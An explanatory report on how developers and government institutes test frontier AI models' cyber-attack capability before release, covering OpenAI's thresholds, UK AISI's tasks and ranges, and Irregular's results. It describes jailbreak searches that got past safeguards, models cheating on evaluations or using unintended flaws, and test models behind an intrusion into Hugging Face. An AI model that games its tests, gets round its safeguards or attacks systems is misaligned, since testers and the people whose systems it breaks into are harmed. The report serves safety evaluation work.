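# Government cyber testing of frontier AI models and developers' own pre-release tests

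## Cyber tests of AI models and the bodies that run them

Cyber tests of AI models are meant to show what an attacker could do with a model that he could not do before. Developers test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, before releasing them to customers or the public. Government bodies in the United States and Britain increasingly run their own tests on the same models. Both sets of tests measure cyber capability, which is how well a model can find, exploit or chain weaknesses in computer systems, alone or with a person.

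Researchers call the difference that a model makes to an attacker "uplift". The most direct way to measure it is an experiment in which one group of people tries to carry out an attack with the model, another group tries without it, and testers compare the two. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that such experiments, modelled on randomised medical trials, increasingly inform decisions about AI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that describes this method and sets its cyber threshold at "material uplift". To reach that threshold, the model would have to help a moderately skilled person, such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking, discover valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation, beyond what public tools and research already allow. The threshold is hard to apply because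 the developer never specifies how much uplift is material.

Uplift can also take different forms. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) defines volume uplift as the number of attackers times the attempts each one makes with AI, divided by the same product without AI. If ten groups that each launch 100 attacks a year become fifteen groups that each launch 200, volume uplift is 3. Target uplift is an existing attacker's move from small victims to larger, richer and perhaps better-defended ones, and the paper offers no simple equation for it. Uplift also depends on who the attacker is. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) models the harm from Claude Mythos Preview, which the American developer Anthropic announced in April 2026. The paper assumes that less capable attackers succeed more often with AI, while state-level operations gain very little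 because they depend on rare access to targets, long-term stealth and strategic intent. These assumptions are not measurements, but they seem reasonable, and they suggest that a threshold that refers only to "an attacker" is too vague.

Much cyber testing leaves people out of the experiment altogether. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gave its tasks to the model alone in the tests it describes in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. This is a stand-in for uplift, and it can mislead in both directions. If a model can do alone what takes a professional several days, an unskilled attacker gains a great deal simply by asking for it. But a model that fails alone may still save a skilled attacker weeks of work. There is no settled American method for closing this gap. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, put out a first public draft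 of guidance, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), only on November 24, with comments open until February 22. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is now the official American term for AI.)

### What goes into a test

A developer saves many versions of a model during training, called checkpoints. Testers may see several before release, and these can perform differently, so a score applies to the checkpoint tested and not to every version with the same product name. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview outperformed the earlier one when UK AISI tested it in May 2026, about a month after the model's launch.

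Safeguards limit what users can get from a model: training it to refuse certain requests, classifiers that screen requests and answers, monitoring, and rules about who gets access. Testers can leave safeguards on to learn what a customer could obtain, or remove them to learn what the model can do without them. Developers supply CAISI with versions that have reduced safeguards, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*.

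The tester also chooses the harness and the token budget. The harness is the software that gives the model its tools, instructions and limits during the test. With a good debugger and a way to keep notes, a model may solve a problem that it would otherwise fail. The token budget is the amount of text the model may read and write in one attempt, counted in tokens (short fragments of words). UK AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt in its largest simulations and found that Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit. A failure therefore shows only that the model did not succeed with that harness and budget.

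The tasks come in roughly three sizes. A capture-the-flag task is a contained hacking exercise that the model solves by retrieving a hidden string, the "flag". These tasks are easy to repeat and mark, and testers can arrange a set of them by difficulty, from beginner to expert. In an exploit-development task, the tester gives the model a piece of software, sometimes with the weakness already identified, and asks for working code that exploits it. This is closer to an attacker's real work, since the software may be a browser or operating system in daily use.

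A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which a model attempts a multi-step attack. UK AISI built its ranges because even expert capture-the-flag tasks test skills in isolation, while a real intrusion links dozens of steps across many machines. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of a whole corporate network. The range has no active defenders and does not penalize the model for actions that would set off an alarm, so UK AISI declined to claim that Mythos Preview could break into well-defended systems.

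### Capability, safeguards and scope

Specialists distinguish between three questions about a model that public discussion often conflates: what it can do, whether its safeguards hold, and whether it stays within its assigned task. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of government AI institutes, lists expert capability assessments separately from "propensity" evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and from studies of human uplift. The security company Gray Swan (2026) similarly divides its public tests into misuse of capabilities, the strength of safeguards, and the conduct of AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision).

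A tester measuring capability wants a result near the model's upper limit, so it makes sense to reduce the safeguards, supply good tools and allow a large token budget. UK AISI notes that it explicitly directed Mythos Preview to attack and gave it the necessary network access. The results are therefore evidence of what the model can do when instructed, but not that it would attack anything unasked.

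To test a model's safeguards, testers pose as users who want forbidden help and look for wording that gets past the refusals. The safeguards can be strong or weak regardless of the model's capability, so even a very capable model may be hard to misuse. If testers leave the safeguards on during a capability test, they may mistake refusals for inability.

On October 16, 2026, NIST (the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency), the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued guidance that gives an official US definition of a "control incident". National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that this is an event in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set on the task, or the means of human oversight. The agencies treat an action as instructed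 if either the operator or an adversary ordered it, so an agent that obeys a command an attacker hid in a web page is following instructions. This distinction seems right, because the remedy for hidden commands is a better defence against hostile text, whereas an agent that leaves its task unprompted presents a different problem.

The same run can still bear on more than one of these questions. Suppose a model retrieves the flag through a hole in the test software instead of the weakness the testers planted. A scorer who checks only the flag records a success, even though the run did not test the intended skill and the model may have gone outside its task. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluation, makes the general point in Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) that a check of the final answer can miss a serious mistake along the way, so evaluators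 have to read the whole sequence of steps.

### Who does the testing

Five kinds of tester were involved in the events of 2026, and none has a general legal power to make an American developer hand over a model for testing before release.

| Tester | Legal footing | Classified information | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Its own policies and voluntary pledges | Only what a government shares | What it chooses, mostly in the "system card" issued with a model |
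| Private firms that developers hire, such as Irregular | Contract with the developer | Only what a government shares | Little of the contract work |
| CAISI | Voluntary agreements with developers | Leads unclassified tests; newer agreements also allow work in classified settings | Guidance, and evaluations of some openly released Chinese models |
| UK AISI | Part of the British government; developers give access voluntarily | Extent not public; works with the National Cyber Security Centre | Selected results, including those on Mythos Preview |
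| National Security Agency (NSA) | Executive Order 14409, with voluntary participation | Yes; leads work on a classified benchmark | No duty to publish results |

A developer knows its own model best, but it also decides how much the public learns. Hiring an outside firm only partly solves this problem because, as the Associated Press points out, the developer can limit the firm's access or stop using it. Gray Swan, which developers pay for private evaluations, says that it funds its public tests itself and keeps full editorial control over those findings. The company is promoting its public tests, but the contrast suggests that its private work is less independent. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked the Associated Press what role remains for government testing if companies set up or hire their own evaluators. Government testing still has a role partly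 because a government tester does not depend on the developer for income and can draw on secret knowledge of how real attackers work.

CAISI began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, within NIST. In 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which NIST (2025) said would be industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government for testing. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes the change as a pivot away from "safety". In late September 2026 an executive order directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* notes that the order kept the existing legal definition for the time being. By October the centre had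 become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. This section uses the older abbreviation, CAISI, throughout.

The centre's position is weaker than its remit suggests. By the Associated Press's figures, its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It lost two directors between April and July 2026. It was not a permanent unit by law, and MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* reports a call in Congress to make it one. In October Reuters relayed a report that three of its senior officials would move to the White House (CNA, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*). The incident guidance and the draft on uplift both appeared in the autumn, so the Associated Press's statement that the centre stopped publishing its research is too broad. The complaint is stronger for evaluations of particular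 models. NIST lists an April evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page features another of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, but by August members of Congress were asking why such reports had stopped.

Britain founded its institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is part of the government's technology department and has no statute of its own, so it too relies on developers' consent. It has more money and continuity than CAISI, and a longer public record of cyber results.

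The NSA, the American signals-intelligence agency, joined this work under Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, and its director decides which models count as "covered frontier models" under the order. The agency is also a prospective customer. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that it wanted "access to all the models", and ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* links that aim to both the testing programme and the agency's wish to acquire the technology faster. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Kosiba did not say which companies were taking part. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found that neither the government nor the companies had to release results, or even confirm that a review had taken place.

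### Why cyber came first

UK AISI had tracked the cyber capability of AI models since 2023, and for most of that time governments had little reason to act quickly on the results. Two years before Mythos Preview, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and withheld it from general release, saying it was too powerful.

That was a developer's claim about its own product, and people disagreed about how far to believe it. The law firm Stephenson Harwood writes in *that mythos moment what really happened and why it matters* that governments concluded they needed independent verification. UK AISI had early access and could compare the model with its predecessors. The law firm says the institute has run the same tests since 2023, but UK AISI itself describes a series of progressively harder ones. The old and new tests still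 overlapped enough for a judgement. UK AISI, which had no stake in the model's sale, called Mythos Preview a step up over earlier frontier models and reported that it could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks without human help. These findings supported Anthropic's central claim.

American policy changed within weeks. CAISI signed agreements with three more developers in May, and the June order made cyber capability the criterion for which models the government should examine early. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) places the order within a longer shift of federal attention from AI safety, in the sense of aligning models with human values, towards security against threats such as cyberattacks. The order treats AI as a strategic asset as well as a new means of attack, so the agencies worried about these models also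 had uses for them.

Another reason is probably that cyber tests are easier to score and repeat. A model either retrieves the flag or does not, and a tester can repeat the attempt many times in a day. Testing whether a model can help with a biological or chemical weapon takes laboratory work or expert judgement of written answers. CAISI's remit names biosecurity and chemical weapons alongside cybersecurity, but public tests in those two areas have taken longer to appear. The data company Scale published the first benchmark from its partnership with CAISI, a chemistry test named DualChem, on October 28, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). That was more than six months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

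## How developers test cyber capability before release

Developers first identify the attacks they fear and set a threshold. They then test the model, judge whether it has crossed the threshold, choose safeguards to match, and decide who may use it. GPT-5.6 Sol is a useful example because OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, published its reasoning for most of these steps. In June 2026, OpenAI previewed Sol to a small group of trusted partners, a limit it said the US government had requested. The company released Sol broadly in July, along with two smaller models, Terra and Luna.

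### From feared attacks to thresholds

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) sets out a threat model, which is an account of who might attack what and what stops them now. It lists three attacks that OpenAI would treat as catastrophic: an intrusion into industrial control systems, a multi-billion-dollar intrusion into international banking, and a flaw in widely used software that would let malicious code spread from machine to machine. The potential attackers are mid-tier states, cyber-terrorist groups and criminal operations. OpenAI thinks they lack the skill, time, hardware or money to carry out such an attack while evading defenders. In its view, a model becomes dangerous when it removes one of those shortages. OpenAI also wants to stop a lesser kind of harm, in which moderately skilled people attack large numbers of poorly defended targets.

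The company bases two thresholds on these fears in its Preparedness Framework, a voluntary policy first published in December 2023. A model has High cyber capability if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It could do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations.

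There are also two ways to reach Critical. The first is to produce working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" against many hardened systems of critical importance, without human intervention. A zero-day is a flaw the software's maker does not yet know about, and a hardened system has extra defences against attack. The second is to devise and carry out an entirely new attack strategy against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

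OpenAI's High threshold therefore depends mostly on volume, and its Critical threshold on difficulty and independence. OpenAI does not specify a number for "many", and "all severity levels" could mean producing one exploit at each level or producing exploits reliably at every level.

Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, explains that a High rating commits OpenAI to tighter security, safeguards against misuse, protections against deceptive behaviour when its own staff use the model heavily, and help for defenders. A Critical rating commits it to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that match that rating. Because OpenAI decides whether a model is Critical and would have to stop work on one that is, there is reason to look closely at how it reaches a finding of "not Critical".

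### The tests on GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI used two tests to judge whether Sol's cyber capability was High and one, with support from the others, to judge whether it was Critical. It ran three more tests, which had no thresholds, to compare models.

The first High test was a set of 63 capture-the-flag tasks from public competitions. OpenAI chose them because an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, had rarely solved them even with a lot of computing power. The tasks covered attacks on websites and on running programs, cryptography, and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). Sol had a Linux machine with common hacking tools and a harness for running commands. It scored 96.7%, well within the High range. Even a much stronger model could gain only about three points, so the test has little room to measure further improvement.

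CVE-Bench, the other High test, uses real vulnerabilities in web applications. The full benchmark has 40 tasks, but OpenAI ran only 34 because it had technical trouble adapting the rest to its systems. The model had no description of the flaw and no source code, so it had to probe each application from outside, as a remote attacker would. OpenAI made three attempts at each task and measured how often a single attempt succeeded, rather than counting a task as solved if any of the three worked. It wanted to measure consistency because an attacker who needs many tries uses more resources and is easier to detect. The GPT-5.6 models did slightly better than earlier generations.

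The tests without thresholds measure several hacking skills separately. ExploitBench measures how far a model can get in exploiting a known flaw. It covers 41 flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. The model receives the vulnerable code, the later fix, a short description of the bug and debugging tools, but no working attack. The grader checks for 16 capabilities, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice. For each flaw, OpenAI counted the different capabilities that Sol showed in any of five attempts and divided by 16, then averaged the results over all 41 flaws. A model that showed eight capabilities on every flaw would score 50% without ever taking control of the program. Penligent, a security vendor, relays a score of 78.5% for Sol.

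ExploitGym gives no such partial credit. Its 869 tasks cover 502 flaws in ordinary C or C++ programs, 181 in V8 and 186 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The model starts with a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It must then write an exploit that runs unauthorised code and retrieves a flag, and an AI judge checks that the exploit used the intended flaw and not a shortcut. OpenAI ran the tasks under time limits of two hours and six hours and plotted the success rate against the amount of text the model produced. Sol had the highest success rate of the OpenAI models compared and achieved the most with a given amount of text.

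SEC-Bench Pro tests whether a model can discover flaws, using 183 confirmed ones in V8 and SpiderMonkey, the engine of the Firefox browser. The model must find the flaw and produce an input that demonstrates it. The grader runs that input on the vulnerable version and on repaired ones to rule out an unrelated crash. OpenAI later found that the public grader often could not trace a failure to the right part of the code, which artificially limited scores, and it built a better grader for its next model.

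All of these tests involve flaws that someone has already found. VulnLMP, the test that OpenAI used for Critical, has no list of known flaws to check results against. OpenAI had Sol look for flaws in widely deployed, hardened software, including browsers. Sol had the source code and a harness that could keep many lines of investigation going for days. A crash counted only as a lead. For further credit, Sol had to produce evidence that others could reproduce, and a separate verifier had to confirm that the flaw gave an attacker some real power.

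Sol found credible memory flaws and sometimes gained partial control over the program, such as reading or altering memory that should have been out of reach. It gained this kind of control through one flaw that its predecessor, GPT-5.5, had used only to cause a crash. But Sol never built a complete working exploit against a real target. OpenAI concluded that Sol could search widely enough but was poor at deciding which leads deserved sustained effort and at turning a crash into something an attacker could use.

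### Irregular's outside results

OpenAI also hired Irregular, a private security firm, to run three sets of its own tests. Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges in FrontierCyber, where the model must break into current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. It solved 7 of 11 in CyScenarioBench, a set of long operations with many stages, and all 22 of the medium and hard Atomic Challenges, which test one skill at a time.

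The last two figures count a challenge as solved if any attempt worked. Sol's average success rate on CyScenarioBench was only 28%. On the Atomic Challenges it averaged 98% in simulated network attacks and 91% in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but 56% in evading detection. These averages would matter more to an attacker who gets one chance at a guarded target.

Irregular judged Sol to be on a par with GPT-5.5 or slightly stronger. OpenAI called the new models "a meaningful step up", and UK AISI found a clearer gain on its own tasks. The difference probably reflects the choice of tasks more than anyone's honesty. Irregular's results still included some worrying discoveries, including a zero-day that let people with read-only access to a widely used database change or delete its contents. The firm also saw continued weakness against hardened targets and in coordinating and concealing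 an operation.

### The argument that ruled out Critical

OpenAI argues, roughly, that a Critical model could produce working zero-day exploits against hardened systems by itself. It concludes that Sol is not Critical because, even with a great deal of computing power, Sol produced no working exploit of critical severity in any of the software projects tested, in their standard configurations. Because Terra and Luna are weaker than Sol on simpler tests, OpenAI concludes that they are not Critical either.

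The weak step is concluding that a model cannot do a task because it failed in testing. That failure is good evidence of inability only if a model with the ability would probably have succeeded under the same conditions.

OpenAI describes the computing power as high and the campaigns as lasting several days, but it doesn't report the token budget, the number of attempts or the number of targets. Ten attempts on two programs would support a much weaker conclusion than a thousand attempts on fifty. OpenAI recognises that results depend on effort. In its August update to Sol, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the company ran capability tests at the maximum reasoning effort to get an upper bound. However, that setting controls how much the model thinks about a problem, not how many problems it works on or for how long.

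Sol's main weakness was choosing among leads. A better harness might partly fix this, for example by having a second copy of the model rank the leads. Outsiders will build harnesses that the developer never tried, so a developer that rules out a capability before release is in effect assuming that none of those harnesses will enable it.

OpenAI describes the VulnLMP campaigns as "supervised and redirected over time" but doesn't make clear who or what redirected them. If people steered Sol away from dead ends and it still failed, the failure is stronger evidence that Sol doesn't meet the Critical definition, which doesn't allow for such help.

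Testers have weeks to examine a model that customers may use for a year or more. The improvement over GPT-5.5 on that one memory flaw also suggests that each model came closer to a full exploit than the last.

VulnLMP bears mostly on the first way to reach Critical, which leaves a separate gap in the argument. The second way, carrying out a new strategy from start to finish against a hardened target, requires tests of long operations. OpenAI reported that Sol could not carry out such attacks by itself, and Irregular's findings on coordination and hardened targets support this, which makes the conclusion more believable than VulnLMP alone would. Ruling out Critical seems to me reasonable on the evidence available in July, but the judgement was about Sol in the set-ups that testers tried, and OpenAI's readers had too little detail to check it.

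Critics challenged the judgement almost at once. Later in July OpenAI disclosed that Sol and a more capable unreleased model, both with reduced refusals for testing, had been behind an intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face during an internal test. Several outside experts told Nolan that this looked like Critical capability. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, asked whether OpenAI disputed that description. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog, thought that the models met the Critical threshold on a plain reading of the policy, though he conceded that the phrase "all severity levels" was open to interpretation. The policy might require a more severe exploit, such as one that gives control of an operating system's kernel. OpenAI did not answer the question directly and promised a technical report.

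The incident is weaker evidence against Sol's rating than it first appeared, because OpenAI later attributed most of the intrusion to an internal research model. It is better evidence that the Critical threshold needs clearer wording. If informed readers cannot tell whether breaking into another company through unknown flaws counts as Critical, the definition leaves too much to the judgment of the company applying it. A similar dispute arose in February over GPT-5.3-Codex. Critics said OpenAI had skipped a safeguard required at the High level, and OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods.

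OpenAI reassessed an updated version of GPT-5.6 Sol on August 6 and kept it at High. For a while afterward, ChatGPT used the August version while the company's coding and work products used the July version. Both were called GPT-5.6 Sol, and each had its own assessment.

### The Critical finding for GPT-6 Astra

One day later, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in its next model, Astra. Before reaching a firm finding, it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. On September 1, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold, making it the first model OpenAI had classified that high.

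The most important evidence came from tests in which OpenAI's experts ran Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives much more detail about these tests than the company had given about VulnLMP. Astra used OpenAI's standard coding harness at a very high reasoning setting, with web access, ordinary research tools and up to 64 subagents (copies of the model working on parts of the problem). The experts could supervise for safety and check results, but they could not offer ideas or steer its research.

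After 29 hours, Astra had a working chain of exploits that escaped the browser's sandbox, the barrier meant to keep a hostile web page away from the rest of the computer. The experts then noticed that this version of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt its exploit to that release, which took another 12 hours. In the operating-system test, Astra went from an ordinary user's access to full control within 12 hours.

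Most of the doubts about Sol's failure don't apply to a success of this kind. The exploit worked, so there is no question of whether the testers tried hard enough. It is still uncertain how far the result generalises, because the definition refers to "many" critical systems, and a browser and an operating system are only two. OpenAI had other evidence, including high scores on exploit benchmarks, but it still had to judge whether those results extended to "many" systems.

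Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen old vulnerabilities in training. In one task it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different one it remembered. OpenAI therefore assembled a new test from 20 serious V8 flaws, disclosed too recently for Astra to have learned about them. On this test, which is much better evidence than the perfect ExploitBench score, Astra still took control far more often than Sol and also found and used two zero-days.

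Irregular made the best direct comparison of the two models in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, because it ran both on the same version of FrontierCyber. The table shows that comparison beside the earlier results on Sol and GPT-5.5.

| FrontierCyber difficulty | GPT-5.5, earlier set | GPT-5.6 Sol, earlier set | GPT-5.6 Sol, later set | GPT-6 Astra, later set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3 of 44 | 5 of 44 | 14% | 63% |
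| Medium | 5 of 80 | 10 of 77 | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 3 of 69 | 4 of 67 | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0 of 12 | 0 of 9 | 0% | 0% |
| All | 11 of 205 | 19 of 197 | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |

Astra solved two and a half times as many challenges as Sol. Comparing Astra's 86 with Sol's original 19 would overstate the gain considerably, because Sol's own score rose from about 10% to 15% between the two sets and nearly tripled on Hard challenges. On the Atomic Challenges, a similar comparison would instead understate the gain. Astra solved 20 of the 22 at least once, fewer than Sol had in July, even though Astra averaged 100% in two of the three skill areas.

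Irregular also saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's Critical finding, since that finding depends on hardened targets. Astra exploited a browser engine in Irregular's tests, but the firm had switched off the browser's content sandbox, so the attack would not have taken over an ordinary user's computer. OpenAI's experts reported a complete escape from the sandbox. The two testers may have used different targets, allowed different amounts of effort or meant different things by "hardened", and they have not published enough to show which of these explains the difference. However, a developer has little to gain from wrongly declaring its own model Critical, so OpenAI's finding deserves more trust than a finding that the model was not Critical would.

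I think Astra's success makes the earlier rule-out of Sol look somewhat more credible. Astra needed 41 hours for the browser and 12 for the operating system, while Sol had campaigns of several days, so lack of time alone probably does not explain Sol's failure. Astra also clearly outperformed Sol on other tests that both models took. On Sandbox Bench, a set of 22 challenges based on the kinds of software that OpenAI uses to contain its models, Astra succeeded on 10 and Sol on one.

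However, OpenAI published no direct comparison of Sol and Astra. It gives no result for Sol in the expert-led tests, and it retired VulnLMP, the capture-the-flag set and CVE-Bench before publishing Astra's results. OpenAI had good reason to retire the last two, which no longer distinguished between strong models. But it had based Sol's rating on VulnLMP only two months earlier, and running that test again on Astra would have shown whether it could detect a Critical model.

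### Anthropic's tests without a cyber threshold

Anthropic tests many of the same skills but has not tied the results to a formal cyber threshold. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the counterpart of OpenAI's framework, sets thresholds for dangers such as help with chemical and biological weapons, but the version that took effect in February 2026 had none for cyber.

Anthropic tested for cyber capability despite having no threshold for it. Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model it withheld in April, is 245 pages long, and a companion article describes individual exploits in detail. Mythos Preview solved every task in Cybench, a public capture-the-flag benchmark, on each attempt, so Anthropic had reached the same limit as OpenAI, with scores too high to show further progress. Its work on real software was more informative. In one case, the model built an attack from fragments of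 the target program's own code and split it across several network packets because it was too long to send in one.

OpenAI has to decide whether a model meets a threshold, and its policy then prescribes certain steps. Anthropic could consider all the evidence on Mythos Preview and withhold the model without first settling what "all severity levels" means. Anthropic used that flexibility cautiously in April, but its policy has no cyber threshold and would not have obliged it to withhold the model. A public threshold, even a badly worded one, seems better for outsiders. Calvin could quote OpenAI's definition and ask the company whether it applied, while a critic of Anthropic's cyber decisions had no equivalent text to quote.

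### Safeguards and the decision to release

OpenAI's policy allows the release of a model rated High if its safeguards reduce the risk enough. Sol's safeguards included refusal training, classifiers that could interrupt an answer, action against suspicious accounts, and a programme that gave vetted security professionals wider access than ordinary customers. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the monitoring system caught 80.6% of the risky cyber activity.

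OpenAI spent the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on a single A100 chip running automated searches for universal jailbreaks, which bypass safeguards for many different forbidden requests. The best one it found initially allowed a 10.0% success rate on a cyber benchmark, and OpenAI reduced that to zero before launch. Four private organisations also tested the safeguards for more than a month, and OpenAI reported that it had dealt with everything they found. However, UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round of testing and expected more to surface.

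OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed a fuller report on the safeguards than the public has seen and made a recommendation, and the company decided that the models could go on general release. It argued in part that Sol was better at finding and repairing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks, so wide access would help defenders more than attackers. OpenAI acknowledged that this advantage might shrink as models improved. The argument also depends on the finding that Sol could not build full exploits against hardened systems. If it could have, and testers were still finding ways around its safeguards, the balance between defenders and attackers would have looked quite different.

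OpenAI could no longer rely on limited capability with Astra, so its case for release depended more on safeguards. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for Sol. Four private organisations again tested the safeguards, and this time they found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's own automated searches did find some, which it then worked to block. One part of that search used about 200,000 hours of computing time, but this figure covers only a portion of the work, so it is not evidence that OpenAI tested Astra less than Sol.

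OpenAI also withheld Astra's advanced cyber functions from most customers. Astra completed 2.4% of test requests to write a working demonstration of an exploit under the default safeguards, and 92% under Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's access programme for defenders. The benchmark results OpenAI published on September 1 came from the less restricted version, so they describe what an approved defender could get from Astra and overstate what an ordinary customer could.

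## How government institutes test cyber capability

UK AISI gives the same tasks to models from different companies, so its results can be used to compare an OpenAI model with one from Anthropic or a Chinese developer. Developers mostly compare a new model with their own earlier ones. By December 2025, UK AISI had studied more than 30 systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The institute starts with short single-skill tasks, then moves to cyber ranges.

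### Single tasks in four grades

UK AISI's short tasks, which it calls "narrow", cover skills such as reverse engineering, web exploitation, cryptography and vulnerability research. The institute grades each task by the experience a person would usually need to solve it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a UK AISI paper, describes four grades. The easiest tasks suit a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst who knows little about security. Apprentice tasks need roughly one to three years of experience in cybersecurity, practitioner tasks three to ten, and expert tasks more than ten. The full suite had 96 tasks in July 2026. The institute uses 70 of these to compare new models with old ones, and only eight of the 70 are expert tasks.

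Each model usually gets five attempts at a task, and its score in a grade is its average success rate. The best models solved under 9% of apprentice tasks in 2023 and about half in 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. No model completed an expert task before April 2025. A year later, the AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of its attempts at expert tasks.

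OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed within weeks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives its success rate on expert tasks as 71.4%, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 52.4% for GPT-5.4. Mythos Preview's rate had been 73% a few weeks earlier, which would put it ahead of GPT-5.5. The rate may have dropped because UK AISI changed the set of tasks or ran more attempts. With gaps this small, it is safer to treat GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview as about equal on these tasks.

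UK AISI thinks hacking skill is increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. If so, the institute has to test every strong general-purpose model, including those whose developers did not try to make them good at hacking.

The score also depends on the token budget. In the April tests, UK AISI allowed up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt in the two easier grades and up to 50 million in the two harder ones. It had concluded from earlier research with Irregular that testers need large budgets to see what recent models can do. Cheating can also make a high score misleading. In July, UK AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

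### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

UK AISI at first adapted public capture-the-flag exercises. It then moved on to building its own ranges because, according to *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025), the public exercises were unrealistic and fairly simple, and they hardly represented the monitoring that a real attacker would have to avoid.

The Last Ones simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four separate sections, called subnets. The attacker starts with access to the network. UK AISI built a route through the network with 32 steps, grouped under nine milestones, and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish.

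Because the steps form a chain, UK AISI can score a model that never reaches the end. It averages the number of steps completed across several attempts, usually ten. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, averaged 16 steps. Mythos Preview averaged 22 in April and became the first model to complete the whole chain.

Because the steps form a chain, a model that gets stuck at step 11 never gets to try step 12, even if it could have done it easily. UK AISI also can't tell from the step count alone whether the model lacked the hacking skill for step 11 or lost track of what it was doing in a long operation.

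Cooling Tower shows this problem more clearly. The range simulates an attack on an industrial control system, which runs a plant's machinery. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack. The first checkpoint of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range, so its failure to finish was very weak evidence about whether it could attack industrial equipment. A model finished The Last Ones before any finished Cooling Tower, even though Cooling Tower has fewer steps, so step counts from the two ranges aren't comparable.

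The table gives the main range results from 2026. The last three rows cover Zero Energy, a harder range that UK AISI used later in the year and that has no planted attack route.

| Model | Range | Result | Tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | Average of 16 of 32 steps | Up to 100 million |
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | The Last Ones | Solved 3 of 10; average of 22 steps | Up to 100 million |
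| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | Cooling Tower | Not solved | Up to 100 million |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | The Last Ones | Solved 6 of 10 | Up to 100 million |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Cooling Tower | Solved 3 of 10 | Up to 100 million |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | Solved 2 of 10, later given as 3 of 10 | Up to 100 million |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Average of 11 steps | Up to 100 million |
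| Kimi K3 | The Last Ones | Solved 1 of 10; average of 17 steps | Up to 100 million |
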